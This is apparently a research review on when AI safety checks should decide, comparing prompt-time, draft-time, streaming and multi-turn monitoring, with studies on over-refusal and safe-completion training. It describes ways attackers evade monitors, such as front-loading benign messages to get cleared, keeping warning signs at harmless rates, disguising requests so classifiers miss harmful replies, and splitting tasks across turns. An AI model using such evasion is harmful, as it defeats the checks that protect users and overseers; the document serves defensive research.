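Waiting helps as long as the system releases nothing harmful in the meantime. A model that drafts its answer privately and checks the draft seems to catch slightly more harm than one that checks only the request, but takes moderately longer to reply. Waiting until the user's intent is clear is less promising, because a careful attacker can keep the evidence inconclusive until the model has answered.

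### The case for waiting

A system that decides early has to rely on signals that often respond to alarming words. With thresholds chosen on ordinary data, the directions that Schwarz tested flagged most of the harmless requests in topic-matched pairs. According to *FreoStream* (2026), missing context causes streaming monitors both to stop replies on sensitive but harmless subjects and to miss harm that the text only implies.

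Later text can correct both errors. Husieva and Alvarez found that attacks became easier to tell from benign conversations as the exchange went on. Chua and colleagues found very little harmfulness signal in requests disguised as code until the model started writing, so a system that decides at the end of such a prompt decides before most of the evidence exists.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) tested the effect of a delay by telling Llama-2-7B-chat to reason through each request before answering. The model then answered 94% of the harmless requests in XSTest that sound alarming, up from 86%, and was no less safe on harmful ones. But the model is several generations old, and the instruction to reflect may have made it more lenient regardless of the extra reasoning.

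### The case for acting early

Nobody can recall text that a user has already read. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) gives this cost a precise form for systems that release a video in chunks:

exposure = harmful frames in all the chunks released before the guard acts

Suppose the harm starts in chunk 4, every chunk from then on has eight harmful frames, and the guard stops the video just before chunk 6. The viewer has seen chunks 4 and 5, so the exposure is 16 harmful frames. For text, exposure would be counted in harmful tokens.

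A guard can catch most harmful answers and still let some harmful text through. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reads a reply one sentence at a time. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, typically early (the median was 7% of the way through), but withheld only 87.7% of the harmful text, even though the researchers had chosen a threshold that favours stopping early over avoiding false alarms.

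Holding text back briefly reduces this drawback. *SentGuard* buffers sentences while it checks them, and does most of the checking while the model writes the next ones. Stopping unsafe replies early also saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply, depending on the benchmark.

Actions are a harder case than text. If an AI agent sends an email or deletes a file that has no backup, stopping the conversation a moment later doesn't undo it. The safety check has to come before the action, even if the system still knows little about the user.

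Another argument for acting early is that a signal can disappear, as Doda saw within jailbreak prompts and Yin and colleagues saw at the end of some models' reasoning. But a system can store an early score and still decide later. Benign prompts also produce high scores partway through, so a high stored score is a better reason for a closer check than for refusal.

Extra reasoning can also make the decision worse. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), current reasoning models rarely explore harmful lines of thought, but when they do, the final answer tends to become harmful too. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) therefore trains models to make the safety decision before they start reasoning. This balanced refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones better than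 two other training methods did, although the models still refused some harmless requests. Deciding early may also lose little when the first sentence of the reasoning already determines the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for some requests.

### Waiting as a sequential test

Statisticians have a standard way to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed it during the Second World War, and inspectors have used it to decide how many items from a factory batch they need to examine. Applied to a conversation, the test compares how likely each message is from a malicious user and from a harmless one, and adds up the logarithms:

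total = sum over messages of log [P(message | malicious) / P(message | harmless)]

The designer chooses two error rates in advance: α, the share of harmless users the test flags, and β, the share of malicious users it misses. The test continues until the total reaches one of two bounds:

- flag the user if the total reaches log [(1 − β) / α]
- clear the user if the total falls to log [β / (1 − α)]

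For a test with a 1% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the upper bound is a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90, and the lower bound is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. Suppose four messages have ratios of 3, 0.5, 10 and 8. Multiplying them in turn, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, gives running ratios of 3, 1.5, 15 and 120. The test flags the user at the fourth message, when the running ratio passes 90.

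If the test's assumptions hold, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. For a harmless user, the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the ratio ever reaches 90, is at most 1/90, or about 1.1%, however long the conversation lasts. Separate checks at each turn don't limit the total chance of a false alarm in this way.

Even if a test is 90 times as likely to flag an attacker as a harmless user, the chance that a flagged user is malicious depends on how common attackers are. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker. Among 100,000 users, the test flags 90 of the 100 attackers and 999 of the 99,900 harmless users. Of the 1,089 flagged users, about 8% are attackers.

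The bound would have to be a ratio of 999 to make that chance 50%, and about 9,000 to make it 90%. A bound of 9,000 means flagging only one harmless user in 10,000. Each increase in the bound requires more evidence, and therefore more messages.

An 8% chance that a flagged user is an attacker may still be enough to act on. The test flags about 11 harmless users for every attacker, so blocking flagged users is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 11 times as much damage as wrongly blocking someone. Help with a biological weapon could do that much damage, but a rude poem is unlikely to.

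### When the attacker chooses the evidence

The test's guarantees depend on assumptions that don't hold in conversations. The test requires the probability of every message under both hypotheses, but nobody knows how likely an attacker is to write a given sentence. A detector's score can replace the likelihood ratio, but only if it is accurate on that kind of conversation.

Multiplying the ratios also treats the messages as independent. A toxicologist might send ten questions about poisons, each three times as likely to come from an attacker as from a typical user. The running ratio would reach 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, even though all ten questions have the same harmless explanation, the person's job.

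The lower bound causes a different problem, because a user who has been cleared can still attack later, whereas a factory batch that passes inspection stays good. If ordinary messages have a ratio of 0.5, four of them bring the running ratio down to about 0.06, and the test clears the user. An attacker could send those four messages first and then start the attack. Some tests avoid this by resetting the running ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that earlier ordinary messages can't offset later suspicious ones. With this reset, however, the limit on lifetime false alarms no longer holds.

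Even without a lower bound, an attacker can slow the test down by choosing its inputs. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a test in which each hypothesis covers a set of probability distributions, and an adversary who has seen all the earlier observations picks the distribution for the next. Modak and colleagues prove that the closest pair of distributions, one from each set, limits how fast the errors can shrink as evidence accumulates.

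An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of harmless users' messages contain a certain warning sign, compared with 60% of a careless attacker's. The average evidence per message from the careless attacker is:

0.6 × log (0.60/0.05) + 0.4 × log (0.40/0.95) = 1.14

The upper bound is log 90, or 4.5, so the test needs about four messages. A careful attacker who keeps the rate down to 10% reveals only 0.02 per message, so the test needs about 220 messages. An attacker who can match the harmless rate of 5% reveals nothing, so waiting never helps. Modak and colleagues rule out this last case by assuming that the two sets don't overlap.

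In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang and colleagues calibrate the threshold on real attacks, so they don't need to know the probabilities. But their guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new strategy.

Attackers need something useful from the model, a constraint that the mathematics leaves out. They can word every message as a harmless user would, but the answers must eventually contain what they want. This is the best argument for examining the answer instead of the user.

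### Judging the answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the request's apparent intent. In one example, two requests ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full but refused the blunter one.

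Safe-completion training instead teaches the model to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, a grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h). The reward is:

r = h × s

The reward teaches the model to help as much as it safely can. A detailed but dangerous answer, with helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, receives a reward of 0. A bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) receives 0.1, while a general overview (h = 0.6, s = 1) receives 0.6.

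OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy covered requests that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing, while the new one covers replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm. Intent still matters to some extent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

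The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment that compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that differed only in its safety training. On about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. People who compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

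In a comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to safe-completion training.

The new models' unsafe replies tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

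One of the largest reported gains was in the controlled experiment, where helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a reply that offers only safety education scores 2, so much of the gain could come from refusals that include an explanation.

Judging each answer separately can also miss harm, because several safe answers can add up to a harmful one, as they did in the exploit tests on Fable 5.1. Yuan and colleagues grade each answer separately, so their results don't show how safe-completion training handles attacks spread over several answers.

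Judging the answer also leaves open when to make the safety decision. The grader in training sees the finished reply, but a model in use has to choose what to write before that reply exists. One solution is to have the model write a short draft first.

### Answer-Then-Check

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, tested this approach, which they call Answer-Then-Check. It works in three steps:

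1. The model summarises the answer it would give, in one to five sentences.
2. It compares the summary with a safety policy and explains whether the summary breaks any rule.
3. It gives the user either a full answer or a refusal. For requests about self-harm, it gives a supportive reply instead.

The user sees only the last step. Cao and colleagues reason that an attacker can disguise a request more easily than the answer to it.

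They trained small models on about 80,000 examples, including harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording. One version learned by imitation and another by reinforcement learning. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Safe replies are averaged over 313 harmful requests, sent plainly and with seven kinds of jailbreak, and refusals over three sets of harmless requests:

| Defence | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
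|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 6.7 |
| Separate classifier checks the finished reply | 87.1 | 7.5 |
| STAIR-DPO, an existing method that reasons about safety | 94.6 | 23.0 |
| Answer-Then-Check, imitation | 95.8 | 5.0 |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 99.6 | 3.2 |

Answer-Then-Check is as safe as the best existing method here and refuses far fewer harmless requests. It also resisted attackers who adapt to the model's replies, although less well. On one such attack, the imitation version gave a safe reply 90% of the time according to the judge used in the table, and 70% according to a stricter judge.

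The classifier in the second row also waits for a complete answer, but it does much worse. Cao and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, as both the filter and one of their judges. They gave the filter the jailbreak prompt with the reply, and the judge the plain request with the reply. As the judge, Llama Guard 3 rated as unsafe 22% of the replies that reached the user. The disguise in the prompt can evidently make a classifier miss a harmful answer that is in its input.

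The model's own check also fails sometimes. For 8.0% of prompts using one kind of jailbreak, the imitation version wrote a harmful summary and judged it safe. The average across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak was 2.4%.

The effect on running time depends on the request. On maths problems, replies from Qwen2.5-7B grew from an average of 550 tokens to 911, and the whole test took 77 seconds instead of 58. On harmful requests, the test took 46 seconds instead of 177, because the unprotected model tends to write very long answers once a jailbreak works. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on maths, coding and general knowledge also fell from 78.0% to 75.5%.

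A variant skips the draft for ordinary questions and runs almost as fast as the original model. In a smaller test, it was slightly less safe than the full method, giving safe replies to 95.0% of harmful requests compared with 96.3%. But skipping the draft means deciding from the request alone that it is ordinary, which is the kind of early decision the method was meant to avoid.

The reinforcement learning version also departs from the original idea, because its reward favours safe summaries as well as safe final answers. In tests, its summaries were almost always safe. A model that writes a safe summary in response to a harmful request has dealt with the harm before the check begins, so this version's 99.6% result is little evidence of whether waiting for the check helps.

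### Has any study changed only the timing?

Nobody seems to have varied the moment of decision while keeping everything else the same. Three experiments come close.

Cao and colleagues trained a version that checks the request instead of a draft, using the same 80,000 requests. This version is their own implementation of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model reasons about a safety policy before answering. It gave safe replies to two kinds of jailbreak 90% of the time, compared with 93% for Answer-Then-Check and 50% for Llama without extra training. The two trained versions refused nearly the same share of harmless requests.

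Most of the improvement therefore comes from training the model to reason about safety at all. Drafting an answer first adds about three points (20 more safe replies out of 626). Even this small difference may not be due to timing, because Answer-Then-Check also differs in writing more text and in checking a draft answer.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples, each with a stock refusal and an explanation, and varied only whether the refusal came at the beginning, middle or end of the reply. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40% of harmless but alarming requests when trained with the refusal at the beginning, 55% with it in the middle and 56% with it at the end. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 52%, 57% and 60%. No version answered more than 4% of plainly harmful requests.

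This comes closest to changing only the timing, and it favours waiting. But the model may decide to refuse before it writes the refusal sentence, as when a reply opens by explaining why something is illegal. Removing the stock sentence worked even better, with 65% answered on Llama and 76% on Mistral. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock sentence teaches models to react to superficial cues. If so, its wording would matter at least as much as its position.

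In the third experiment, from *Conf-Guard*, Zhang and colleagues ran their monitor both before and after the model wrote each reply. When the monitor halted 5% of benign conversations, it missed 58% of human-written attacks before the reply and 47% after it for a model instructed to comply readily. For the standard model, it missed 62% before and 20% after. Waiting for the reply made almost no difference on attacks written by language models.

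However, a miss means something different in the two settings. A monitor that runs before the reply misses an attack if it lets the first malicious message through. A monitor that runs after the reply misses an attack only if a harmful reply reaches the user. A standard model refuses some malicious messages by itself, which probably explains part of the larger drop.

A cleaner experiment would use one model and one checker on the same conversations. The checker would run at the end of the prompt, after the reasoning, after a private draft and during the reply. Its threshold at each point would be set to flag the same share of harmless conversations, and success would always mean that no harmful text reached the user. A control in which the model writes an equally long but irrelevant draft would show whether the benefit of drafting comes from the draft's content or from the extra computation.

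### Choosing a moment and a response

The possible moments differ in what the system knows and in what could already have gone wrong:

| Moment of decision | Evidence available | Harm already possible | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The request and earlier turns | None from this reply | Reacts to alarming words and misses disguised requests |
| After reasoning | The model's interpretation of the request as well | None, if the reasoning is hidden and the model has taken no actions | The reasoning talks the model into complying |
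| After a private draft | The intended answer | None, if the draft stays hidden | The check approves a harmful draft |
| During the reply | The reply so far | Everything the user has already read | Stops too late, or stops harmless text because of a keyword |
| Across turns | The whole conversation | Every earlier reply and action | The attack succeeds before the evidence adds up |

A system can check at several of these moments. For text, the best single check is on the private draft, because it shows what the answer would contain before anyone else can read it. For an agent, the equivalent is to check each proposed action before the agent takes it. The system still needs to track the conversation across turns, since only the full history can reveal a harmful task that someone has split into harmless parts.

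Besides answering or refusing, the system can leave out operational detail, ask a question or pass the case to a slower reviewer. These milder responses do less damage when the system is wrong, so it can use them on weaker evidence.

An invented set of costs shows the effect. Suppose a user has reached the bound in the earlier example and has an 8.3% chance of being malicious:

| Response | Cost if the user is harmless | Cost if the user is malicious | Average cost |
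|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Less detailed answer | 2 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0 | 9.2 |

The less detailed answer is the best choice here. With these values for how bad each outcome is, that holds whenever the chance of malice is between about 2% and 29%, so the system doesn't have to wait until it is nearly certain. The result depends on those values, and a less detailed answer is useless to someone who needs the omitted detail.

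For some requests, a partial response is better than a refusal even when the system is certain about the risk. Cao and colleagues compared supportive replies with flat refusals on 153 requests related to self-harm, most of them in jailbreak wording. Two judge models preferred the supportive reply from their Llama model about 95% of the time. *ALTSTEER* similarly steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

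Asking a question makes a harmless user send one extra message, and it provides evidence only if attackers would answer it differently. Referring uncertain cases to another reviewer doesn't depend on the user's honesty. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the guard was wrong on 17.2% of all cases, but on only 5.5% of those that remained after it referred the half it was least confident about. It would therefore have been wrong on about 29% of the referred cases, so referral is worthwhile only if the second reviewer's error rate is far enough below that to justify the delay.
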